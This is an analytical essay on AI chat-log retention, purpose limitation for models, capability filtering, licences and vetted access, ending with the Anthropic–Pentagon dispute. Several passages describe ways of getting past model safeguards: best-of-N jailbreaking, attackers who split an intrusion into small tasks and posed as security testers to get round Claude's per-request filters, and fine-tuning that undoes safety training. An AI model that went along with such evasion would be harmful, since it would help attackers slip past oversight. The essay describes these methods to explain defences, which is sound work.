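All these companies hand over data when the law compels them to. OpenAI's US policy also allows it, within the law, to share a user's data with government authorities if it determines "in our sole discretion" that the user has broken the law or OpenAI's own terms. It may also do so to protect the safety of its users or the public. Anthropic's February 2025 policy allowed disclosure to help with investigations, or where the company judged it necessary to protect someone's health or safety.

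These clauses allow the companies to report users but don't require them to. A developer that reads a credible threat in a flagged chat may call the police, and most people would probably want it to. But the same wording would also let OpenAI report someone for much less, and users have no say in the threshold. US law does require OpenAI to report child sexual abuse material, so when its scanners flag an image, OpenAI keeps it for a person to check, even if the customer has zero data retention.

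### The New York Times lawsuit

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. It wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how users get the model to produce Times articles. Private conversations thus became evidence in a dispute that had nothing to do with the people who wrote them.

By June 2025, OpenAI was under a court order to keep consumer ChatGPT conversations and API data indefinitely, including chats that users had deleted. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI said the order fundamentally conflicted with its privacy commitments, though those commitments include an exception for legal duties. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the education plan or customers with zero data retention, whose data OpenAI didn't store.

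OpenAI's duty to store new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still holds some data from April to September of that year. It says that only a small, audited legal and security team can access this data, and only to meet legal obligations. So OpenAI can restrict a set of logs to a single purpose when it has to.

The second dispute was over giving the logs to the other side. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. By November 2025 the dispute was about 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, which OpenAI had picked at random, excluding business customers, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million.

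OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the news organisations suing it. It argued that 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with them, according to Analytics Insight. Wang refused. She considered the whole sample relevant to both the infringement claim and OpenAI's accusation that the Times had manipulated evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*. She also found that OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk, given the court's protective order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025).

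District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026 (Berg, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*, 2026). He wrote that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (quoted in ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). OpenAI complied. In March, Wang told it to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

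The court considered privacy. OpenAI removed identifying details first, strict controls limit what the plaintiffs can copy, and much of the material is restricted to lawyers. These measures make a leak less likely and less harmful, but software that strips names can easily miss other identifying details, such as a user's description of their own job, town and divorce.

A sample could reach back to 2022 only because OpenAI keeps chats until users delete them. If OpenAI had deleted chats after, say, 90 days, the Times would have had far fewer to request. Disclosure by one company can also weaken another's case for refusing. OpenAI complains that both the Times and the judge relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million of its users' conversations in a different lawsuit.

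### Why developers want to keep logs

The lawsuit is a good reason to delete everything quickly, but some misuse can't be seen in any single conversation. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each version may look unremarkable, but hundreds from one account look suspicious. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives this example and adds that state espionage and data extortion may be detectable only when Anthropic's software can analyze many requests together. A thief with a company's stolen login looks like an employee until someone compares the new traffic with the old. OpenAI makes the same point about AI agents, which may keep acting after a user has told them to stop.

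When Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, it began to require that all business traffic on them be stored for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero data retention. Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. By default, no employee can read it. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, except in rare cases such as an investigation or a legal duty to keep it.

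This comes close to what a strict data-protection lawyer would ask for: a stated purpose, a short period, few readers and a record of every reading. Many customers still objected. Banks told Anthropic that they had to notify their own customers and amend contracts whenever a new company held their data. Law firms and drug companies have rules about who may see privileged or confidential material, so any reviewer at Anthropic was a problem, however trustworthy. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models.

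They had a point, because a hacker, a curious employee or a court can get at a log kept purely for safety but not one that has been deleted.

It is difficult to say how long logs need to be kept, because Anthropic and OpenAI give examples rather than numbers, and one can't tell how many more attacks six months of logs would reveal than one month. Thirty days should be plenty for catching someone who sends hundreds of requests in an afternoon, but a patient intelligence service could spread its work over a year. Developers can reduce the risk to users by keeping safety scores longer than the text, as Anthropic does with its consumers. A record that an account set off the biological-weapons filter eleven times helps to identify a repeat offender, and a thief would learn much less from it than from the conversations.

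### Keeping safety logs apart

One compromise is to let developers keep logs for safety but not use them for training or product work. Google does a modest version of this. If a user turns off saved activity, Google still stores chats for 72 hours, to respond and to protect its services and the public, but doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback. Anthropic's 30-day rule is a stronger version for businesses. Both limits are promises by the company that holds the data, and "safety" can be interpreted broadly. Training a better detector of harmful requests surely counts as safety work, but training the chatbot to refuse them is arguable.

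In August 2026, OpenAI proposed a design that relies less on trust, while Anthropic was requiring data logs, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the system, called Private Safety Processing. Conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure or are stored at OpenAI, encrypted with a key that only the customer has. Software looks for patterns across related conversations. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the problem, but its staff don't see the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more with OpenAI, for instance to appeal against a ban.

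About two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar system, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic's automated systems send flags straight to the customer, whose own staff review them.

The two designs differ in who acts on an alarm. Anthropic's works well against a stolen login or a misbehaving agent, because the customer is the victim and wants to know, but it works badly if the customer is the culprit. A front company using the model to develop malware would be reviewing its own alerts, so Anthropic would have to depend on its other safeguards, such as the filters that check each request as it arrives. OpenAI can cut off such a customer based on its signal, but its staff can't read the conversation to check whether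 the alarm was false. Either way, a developer that keeps no text loses some ability to investigate, which is presumably why OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep and read the content its classifiers flag.

Willing's headline that Anthropic had dropped its requirement was a little premature. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day minimum was still the default for its strongest models in November 2026, including Fable 5.2. Eligible customers could have zero retention until the new system was ready, but Anthropic could withdraw the arrangement. Neither system is for consumers, who have no security team to receive the alerts or infrastructure to store the logs, so their flagged conversations stay with the developer.

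## Can a general-purpose model be held to a purpose?

A privacy notice can limit what a developer does with its users' conversations, but not what people later do with a model trained on them. The GDPR doesn't limit those later uses either if the developer keeps personal data out of the weights. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose giving every trained model a purpose that binds whoever holds the model. This suits a model that does one thing, but the usual objection is that a general-purpose model has no particular purpose to hold it to.

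### A hospital, an insurer and a voice model

Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a lawyer, imagine a research group at a public university hospital that wants to diagnose psychiatric illness from speech. Patients volunteer recordings and medical records to help improve diagnosis and treatment. The group anonymises the data and trains a model that estimates from a recording whether the speaker has, for example, depression or an anxiety disorder. The group trains the model carefully enough that its weights contain no personal data either.

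The hospital then passes the model to an insurance company, which runs it on recordings of calls to its hotline to estimate how risky each caller is to insure. The GDPR doesn't prevent the transfer, because the weights are anonymous. It does apply when the insurer scores a caller, but the insurer can ask for consent, and applicants who refuse won't get insurance. The insurer could also build the hospital's model into a larger one that outputs only an overall risk score. Nobody at the company would then see a diagnosis, though the diagnosis would still affect the score.

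The insurer could also obtain the anonymised recordings and train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think this is realistic, and point out that UK Biobank, a large store of medical research data, shared anonymised datasets with insurance companies.

One proposal defines purpose limitation separately for models and for training datasets. Under the rule for models, people may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the original collector gathered the training data. Under the rule for datasets, people may train a model on a dataset only if they can prove what the original collector gathered it for, and only if the training and the use of the model follow that purpose.

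The rule for datasets creates a duty that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call "backward accountability". Anonymous data could still circulate, but anyone who trained a model on them would have to find out where they came from and why they were collected. Without this duty, the data could pass through several companies and reach an insurer without any company being clearly responsible. Neither the patients nor the insurer's callers can trace the data that far.

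The limit has three objectives. It should make everyone who reuses, alters or passes on a model accountable for keeping to its purpose, and it should let regulators supervise models even when no personal data are involved. It should also limit harm to people who aren't in the training data, an objective that departs from data-protection law. The GDPR protects the patients who gave the recordings, but a patient who volunteers for the study helps to create a model that can guess the mental health of anyone whose voice the insurer can record. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want to regulate possession of such a model, not just each use of it.

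To enforce the limit, they want anyone who trains or reuses a model to assess beforehand what else people could do with it, including things the creator doesn't intend. If the assessment revealed high-risk uses, the creator would have to register the model in a public database. The regulator could then bar the creator from publishing the weights and require "hosted access" instead, where the model stays on the creator's servers and only approved users can send it requests.

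### Why existing law lets the insurer have the model

Under the GDPR, the purpose limit on the patients' data does not carry over to the insurer's use of the model. It binds the hospital only until the data become anonymous weights. The insurer's results are personal data again, but they are about the callers, who never took part in the study.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also criticise the GDPR's purpose limitation rule itself. They consider the criteria of its compatibility test insubstantial and arbitrary, and complain that companies can avoid the test by getting consent and that regulators rarely enforce the rule. The presumption that research is a compatible purpose creates another loophole, since researchers can easily bring personal data into a project and the resulting anonymous model can be shared with anyone.

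The EDPB has since set a strict standard for calling a model anonymous, so fewer models will fall outside the GDPR than Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier feared. But that helps the callers only if the hospital anonymised the model badly.

The EU's AI Act was still a draft when Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier wrote their proposal, an earlier version of which they had presented in November 2023 (*New paper alert*, 2024). The Act's duties depend on a system's risk, which depends largely on the "intended purpose" its provider declares, so a provider could declare a harmless purpose to avoid the stricter rules. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would rather have a regulator determine the purpose from the system's possible uses. They also object that the duties start when a provider puts a system on the market, not when it trains the model, and that the Act doesn't treat transferring a model to another company as a risk.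 The provider of a high-risk system must disclose why the data was originally collected, but doesn't have to show that the new use fits that purpose.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also object to the draft's exemption for open models, whose weights anyone can download. The draft exempted these models unless they posed a "systemic risk", and it presumed that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations did. They argue that a much smaller model can still discriminate against people, and that the exemption encourages companies to publish models to avoid the rules.

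The final Act lists pricing of life and health insurance as a high-risk use, so the insurer's system would have to meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. But the insurer could still obtain the model.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule would forbid this, but it may also forbid too much. Their definition allows no new purposes, although elsewhere they write of "compatible" ones. Suppose a suicide-prevention line wanted to use the voice model to decide which callers to answer first. This might not count as psychiatric care, so a strict regulator could reject a use that most of the patients would have welcomed. The rule would also be easier to enforce against the hospital, a known institution with a registered model, than against an insurer that has hidden the model inside a larger one.

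### The argument from generality

A hospital can easily state what a voice model is for. The developer of a general-purpose model can't, and the argument that no purpose limit could therefore bind such a model goes like this:

1. A purpose limit works only if the developer states the purpose before training, because otherwise there is nothing to compare later uses with.
2. A general-purpose model has uses that nobody can list in advance.
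3. The developer must therefore either state a purpose broad enough to cover the unknown uses, such as "answering questions and writing text", or name a few particular uses.
4. The broad purpose forbids nothing, because a phishing email is text too.
5. The narrow purpose is untrue from the start, because the developer knows that people will use the model for plenty of other things.

So the limit is either empty or broken on the first day.

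The argument predates chatbots and comes from the debate about big data, in which companies searched huge datasets for patterns that nobody had predicted. A company that doesn't know what it will find can't tell people beforehand what it will do with it. Zarsky (2017), in *Incompatible*, argued that the GDPR's rule on specifying purposes could not be reconciled with big data analysis, and said the same of three other parts of the law, including the duty to collect as little data as possible. Mayer-Schönberger and Padova (2016), in *Regime Change?*, had reached a more mixed conclusion, that the GDPR tightened the rules on collecting data but less clearly restricted their reuse.

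During the GDPR negotiations, the Council proposed weakening the rule by letting a company reuse data even for an incompatible purpose if its legitimate interests overrode those of the person concerned. *On the death of purpose limitation*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, defended this as the only workable way to protect people in an age of big data. The final GDPR left the clause out.

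*Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* (Funta and Kohlenz, 2026) argues that machine learning makes the conflict worse, partly because a model's workings are more opaque than those of ordinary data analysis. General-purpose models add another difficulty. In the big-data case, the company didn't know what it would find, but it could go back and ask permission once it had found something. With a chatbot, customers choose the uses, millions of times a day, and the developer may never learn what most of them were.

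Still, the fourth step is too quick. "Medical care", which Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give as an example of a purpose, covers more uses than anyone could list, but it plainly excludes pricing insurance. A broad purpose can still rule out uses if people can recognise its limits. The developer of a general-purpose model wants to sell it to hospitals, insurers and nearly everyone else, so it won't accept a purpose with limits. The problem is therefore partly commercial. A developer could train a large language model and offer it only for medical care. That limit would be meaningful, but the developer would give up most of its revenue.

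However, the argument seriously weakens Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's own definition, which ties a model to the purposes for which someone collected its training data. Most of a language model's training text comes from the web. If the developer counts as the collector, its purpose was to train a general-purpose model, so the rule permits any use. If the relevant purposes are instead those of the people who wrote the text, the model has to respect the purposes for which people wrote millions of recipes, quarrels and product reviews, and no use would comply with the rule.

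There are three main replies to the argument from generality, and each moves the limit somewhere else.

### Listing capabilities

A developer that can't list a model's uses may still be able to list its capabilities, which is CNIL's solution. A model has fewer capabilities than uses, and a regulator can test whether it has any that the developer left off the list.

Many capabilities serve both good and bad purposes. Programmers and attackers both need to find flaws in an operating system, whether to repair or exploit them. A list of permitted uses that includes "finding software flaws" allows both, but leaving it out prevents the people who maintain the software from using the model for that work.

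Developers also can't always predict capabilities. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to its open model K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of hacking ability. A version of the new model solved 90.5 per cent, though Moonshot had not set out to train it to hack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the skill rose steadily with more training, and that Moonshot traced it to security material in the general data and security exercises among the many training tasks. An honest list drawn up beforehand might have read "writing computer code", which would not have helped a regulator foresee the jump.

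A list would be more useful if the developer had to update it. Moonshot noticed the jump because it kept testing the model during training. A rule could require such tests and make the developer stop and justify itself whenever a model acquired a listed dangerous capability. That would be a sensible safety rule but not much of a purpose limit, since it would depend on what the model had become rather than on the developer's stated purpose.

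### Limiting each deployment

Another reply is that although the model has no purpose, each service built on it does. A bank's chatbot answers questions about accounts, and a hospital's transcription tool writes up consultations. The bank can state its chatbot's purpose beforehand, and a regulator can check whether the chatbot has started to do something else. The ICO takes this approach by treating each application as having a purpose separate from training. The AI Act does too, since a change of intended purpose can require a new assessment of the system.

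This reply answers the argument from generality for many products, but it works worst for general assistants such as ChatGPT. Such an assistant is also a deployment, and its purpose is to help with more or less anything. Most members of the public use these models through general assistants.

It also doesn't help against a purpose that is clear but harmful. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's insurer could comply by truthfully stating that it uses the voice model to assess risk and then using it for nothing else. To object, a regulator would need a rule that ties the insurer to the reason patients gave their recordings, or an outright ban on that use.

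Someone also has to control the deployment. While the weights are on the developer's servers, the developer can use licences and vetted access to refuse service to a customer who strays from the agreed use. Once someone else has a copy of the weights, they can deploy the model for any purpose without telling anybody. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the stated purpose should bind everyone who downloads an open model. It could certainly bind a company that sells a product based on the model, but it would hardly restrain an anonymous person running the model at home.

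### Removing dangerous abilities

The remaining reply is to make the model unable to do the harmful thing, so nobody has to check anyone's purpose. Such a limit would hold against a thief, a dishonest employee and the company's own management, at least until one of them retrained the model. Ordinary safety training doesn't achieve this, because someone with the weights can usually undo it with a few hundred steps of further training. Several research groups have therefore tried to stop models from learning dangerous material.

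In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. One was trained on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological weapons removed. A filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

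They then tested the models on biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge but are not dangerous. They had to prepare the questions carefully, because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and reasoning were unaffected.

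The researchers next simulated an attack by trying to teach the filtered models the knowledge they had missed. The models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly broke one of the rival safeguards.

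The result is good, but O'Brien and colleagues are careful about how much it proves. Their attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined group could run a much longer one. They think good training material would be harder to get, since the dataset and tests they used had cost others more than $200,000 to make. A more worrying weakness is that filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given. When the researchers added the relevant scientific abstract to each question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics, resisted this, but no combination of defences resisted an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. The models were also tiny by current standards, with Kimi K3 having about 400 times as many parameters.

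Some evidence suggests that filtering training data works better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, so an article about farming could stay in the training data without its one sentence about vaccines. They measured success by how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For their largest models, this was about 1/7,000 of the computation the filtered model had used, compared with roughly 1/30 when they filtered whole documents. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little of their biology knowledge. Filtering became more effective with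 each increase in size, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through or pick it up from search results.

All these methods need someone to label the dangerous text, and labels are often wrong. When O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98 per cent of the hazardous biology, more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found a way to tolerate some of these mistakes. They reserved a small part of the model for the unwanted subject and trained it so that text labelled as that subject changed only that part. Unlabelled text on the same subject then tended to change it too. After training, they set the weights in that part to zero.

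They tried this with biology on a 254-million-parameter model trained on the English Wikipedia. The method made training on other subjects about 6 per cent less efficient. To restore the lost biology, an attacker had to train the model on 92 million tokens, against 13 million after a leading method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Strict filtering did just as well on this measure, but only by also removing medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Ordinary weights have no separable parts, but a developer can create one with this method if it plans to do so before training. It could then in principle keep two copies, one with the biology and one without, and use them for different purposes.

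### What happened at Moonshot

Moonshot tried something similar on a real product with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Before releasing K3.1 Pro, it removed security-related data from two late stages of training but kept the general coding tasks. In its test, as Maier describes it, the model got the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to run its own commands on the machine. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent, so removing the data doubled the failure rate. The released version was still far better at hacking than K3. Moonshot reported a score of 85.7 per cent for DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash.

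The UK's AI Security Institute has since tested the released model on simulated computer networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well on three of them as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, and that neither model completed the hardest. K3.1 Pro was the first open model to reach that level.

It is not entirely clear why the filtering worked so much better in the experiments. One reason is probably that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3, so its cuts came after the base model had already learned a good deal from unfiltered text. The other reason probably matters more. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, and doesn't suit general tendencies such as rudeness. Recipes for a pathogen are precise knowledge of this kind. Hacking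 is largely a matter of understanding code very well, which Moonshot wanted its model to do, so it could have cut the score much further only by damaging the product.

Moonshot wanted only to avoid pushing open models beyond what the best closed ones could already do. It argued that open access also helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that nobody has reviewed for years. These arguments are reasonable, but they amount to a policy on the pace of release and don't limit what anyone uses the model for.

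Even completely removing an ability from a model wouldn't amount to a purpose limit, because vaccine researchers would lose it along with terrorists. Rathi and Radford accept that filtering is a poor tool for knowledge with both good and bad uses. They suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted users, and found that a developer could put the missing material back fairly easily. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping a single filtered model and connecting it to a database of sensitive knowledge only when a trusted user is asking. The main weakness of their method is that a filtered model can use whatever it reads, but here that lets the developer allow some purposes. Someone still has to decide who is trusted and for what, which brings purpose back into the system. A database is much easier to control than a set of weights because it has entries and access records.

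### Data, logs and weights

The strength of the argument from generality depends on what the limit covers. It doesn't work against limits on account and payment data, because a company knows why it holds a customer's card number.

Text gathered for training is a harder case. The developer can't tell people what the finished model will do, however carefully it words the purpose. It can still promise to use the text only for training, and not to build profiles of the people in it. Tracing the purpose of every web page would be hopeless, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's duty to trace origins makes sense for datasets collected from particular people for a particular reason, such as medical records, school records or a company's support chats. There are far fewer of these, and they contain most of what people would mind seeing reused.

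The argument that a general-purpose model can't be held to a purpose mostly fails for user logs. A company can allow or forbid each common reason for reading a log without knowing what its models will be able to do. Training is the one use with an open-ended result, but a rule can still allow or forbid training on a conversation. The limit that OpenAI put on its litigation data also applies regardless of how general ChatGPT is.

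For weights, the argument against purpose limitation is strongest when the limit covers what people ask the running model to do. The developer can narrow particular deployments and remove some knowledge, but a general assistant will still be useful for harmful purposes that nobody listed in advance. Developers have the same difficulty limiting their own staff, who use unreleased models for many kinds of work.

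The argument is much weaker against a limit on how staff handle the weights file. They may need to install the model on a server, train it further, test it or back it up, and an engineer who copies the weights to a personal drive is doing none of those things. The list of tasks will stay about the same length however capable the model becomes.

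## Do licences, usage policies and restricted access keep models to permitted uses?

Developers limit how customers use their models mainly by contract. Nearly all publish a usage policy, which lists things that customers agree not to do. How well developers can enforce the policy depends on how they release the model.

Suppose a user asks a model to write software that steals bank passwords. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can inspect the request, refuse it, keep a record and close the account. If the user runs published weights elsewhere, the developer never sees the request. If it hears about the misuse from someone else, it can do little except sue, and only if it can identify the user and a court has jurisdiction over them.

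Some customers also run a private copy of an unpublished model on their own systems or a contractor's. The developer has a contract with these customers and knows who has the model, but it may see no more of what they do with it than if it had published the weights. The US military has used Anthropic's Claude this way.

### Licences for published weights

A developer that publishes weights puts its usage policy in the licence. In 2022 BigScience, an international research collaboration, released a language model called BLOOM under a Responsible AI License, or RAIL. The licence bans 13 uses, including exploiting children, giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on BLOOM, or a model built from it, must impose the same bans on the next user. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) estimated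 that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted licences of this kind by the end of 2023.

A RAIL licence reverses purpose limitation by naming the forbidden uses and allowing the rest. Its drafters didn't have to predict every use of a general-purpose model, only the harmful ones, but the licence permits any harmful use they missed.

Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models bans military uses and espionage, among other things, and a user who breaks the licence terms can lose the licence and have to delete the model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used Llama despite the ban. Six researchers, some from institutions under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. They needed only about 100,000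 records of military dialogue. Two researchers at a state-owned aviation company had used Llama 2 to work on jamming strategies for electronic warfare.

Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered given how much China was spending on AI. That is a fair point about the harm but a weak defence of the policy. No lawsuit is known to have followed, and one would probably have achieved little, because an American court can't make the Chinese army delete the model. Three days after the report, Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, as an exception to the same ban. Until then, the ban had probably restrained the American military more than the Chinese one, because the American military's lawyers check licences.

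The legal basis for such licences is also uncertain. Copyright protects the work of human authors, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers model weights, which are numbers produced by training. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on contract law, which binds the person who accepted the terms but probably not someone who gets the weights from them.

Licences still prevent some forbidden uses. A hospital's lawyers will usually stop it from using a model in a way the licence forbids, and a cloud company may refuse to host a service that breaks a licence. But the users developers worry about most are less likely to comply.

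### Catching misuse of hosted models

Developers that host their models can look for misuse, and some publish what they find. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its policies since February 2024, when it began publishing reports on misuse. Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then threatened to publish it unless they paid (*Threat Intelligence Report*, August 2025).

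*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts a more sophisticated case that Anthropic reported in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had automated most of an attack on about 30 targets using Claude, a commercially available model, with its own software built around it. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that the attackers got into a small number of the targets. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

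The attackers had split the work into small tasks and lied about their purpose, telling Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. A filter that checks one request at a time can't reliably tell a hired tester from a spy, so the developer needs to know something about the user or see what the user does next.

Banning accounts also works badly against people who can get new ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies reached it through resellers, who ran large numbers of accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic closed.

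These reports are good evidence that developers catch some serious misuse, but poor evidence of what share they catch, because nobody knows how many networks OpenAI missed. A higher total next year could mean more misuse or better detection. The developers also choose which cases to publish, and outsiders usually can't check them. The reports don't show what a banned user did afterwards. A hacker who loses a Claude account can download a strong open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

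Even so, a developer that publishes its weights can't produce a report like this. Reuters learned about ChatBIT only because its makers wrote academic papers about it.

### Vetted access

When the same request could be innocent or criminal, a developer can check who is making it. Anthropic sells its strongest models this way. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, but when its safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model answers instead, usually Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Mythos answers more of these questions itself.

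According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program, and life-sciences researchers can apply through a similar one. Access has widened since Anthropic began this arrangement in June 2026, when it worked with the US government to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. R&D World reported that the life-sciences programme for Mythos 5.1 was by invitation to selected American organisations.

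Approved researchers can thus use abilities that Anthropic withholds from the public. Ordinary customers don't seem to lose much outside the restricted subjects. On a test of AI agents doing scientific research, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent. Anthropic's comparison gives only Mythos's score for hacking, so it doesn't show how much the safeguards reduce that ability.

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. RUSI lists two tiers from the GPT-5.5 generation, GPT-5.5 with trusted access and GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic's comparison includes a later GPT-6 Cyber. Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's programme and then applied to Anthropic's, found the two similar (*Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*).

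Vetting establishes who the customer is and what line of work it is in. This is useful evidence of purpose, but it isn't proof, and it is little help in judging any particular request. A tester at an approved security firm could use the model to break into a former employer, and the firm's approval would make this easier because the model would refuse less. The developer could still inspect the traffic. But the restrictions are in the filters and accounts, not in the weights, so somebody who stole the weights would get the unrestricted model.

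RUSI's main complaint is about accountability. It accepts that there are good reasons for tiered access, but asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what an applicant can do after a refusal. A hospital in Kenya may need to find the vulnerabilities in its network as badly as an American bank does, but it has no right to access.

Developers don't fully control who can use their models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The government cited national security and a disputed flaw in the model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't easily block only foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone and restored access later. The hosting that lets a developer cut off a criminal also lets a government have every foreign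 customer cut off in a day.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can easily keep a purpose limit in a contract when the customer is small and wants the product. In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) to two limits the department didn't want.

The military had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for the military was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

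Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these bans. Claude ran on systems belonging to the department or its contractors, and after delivering a model, Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The software scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only through the press, if at all.

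In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two bans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

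Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal decisions. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was never written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the military, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

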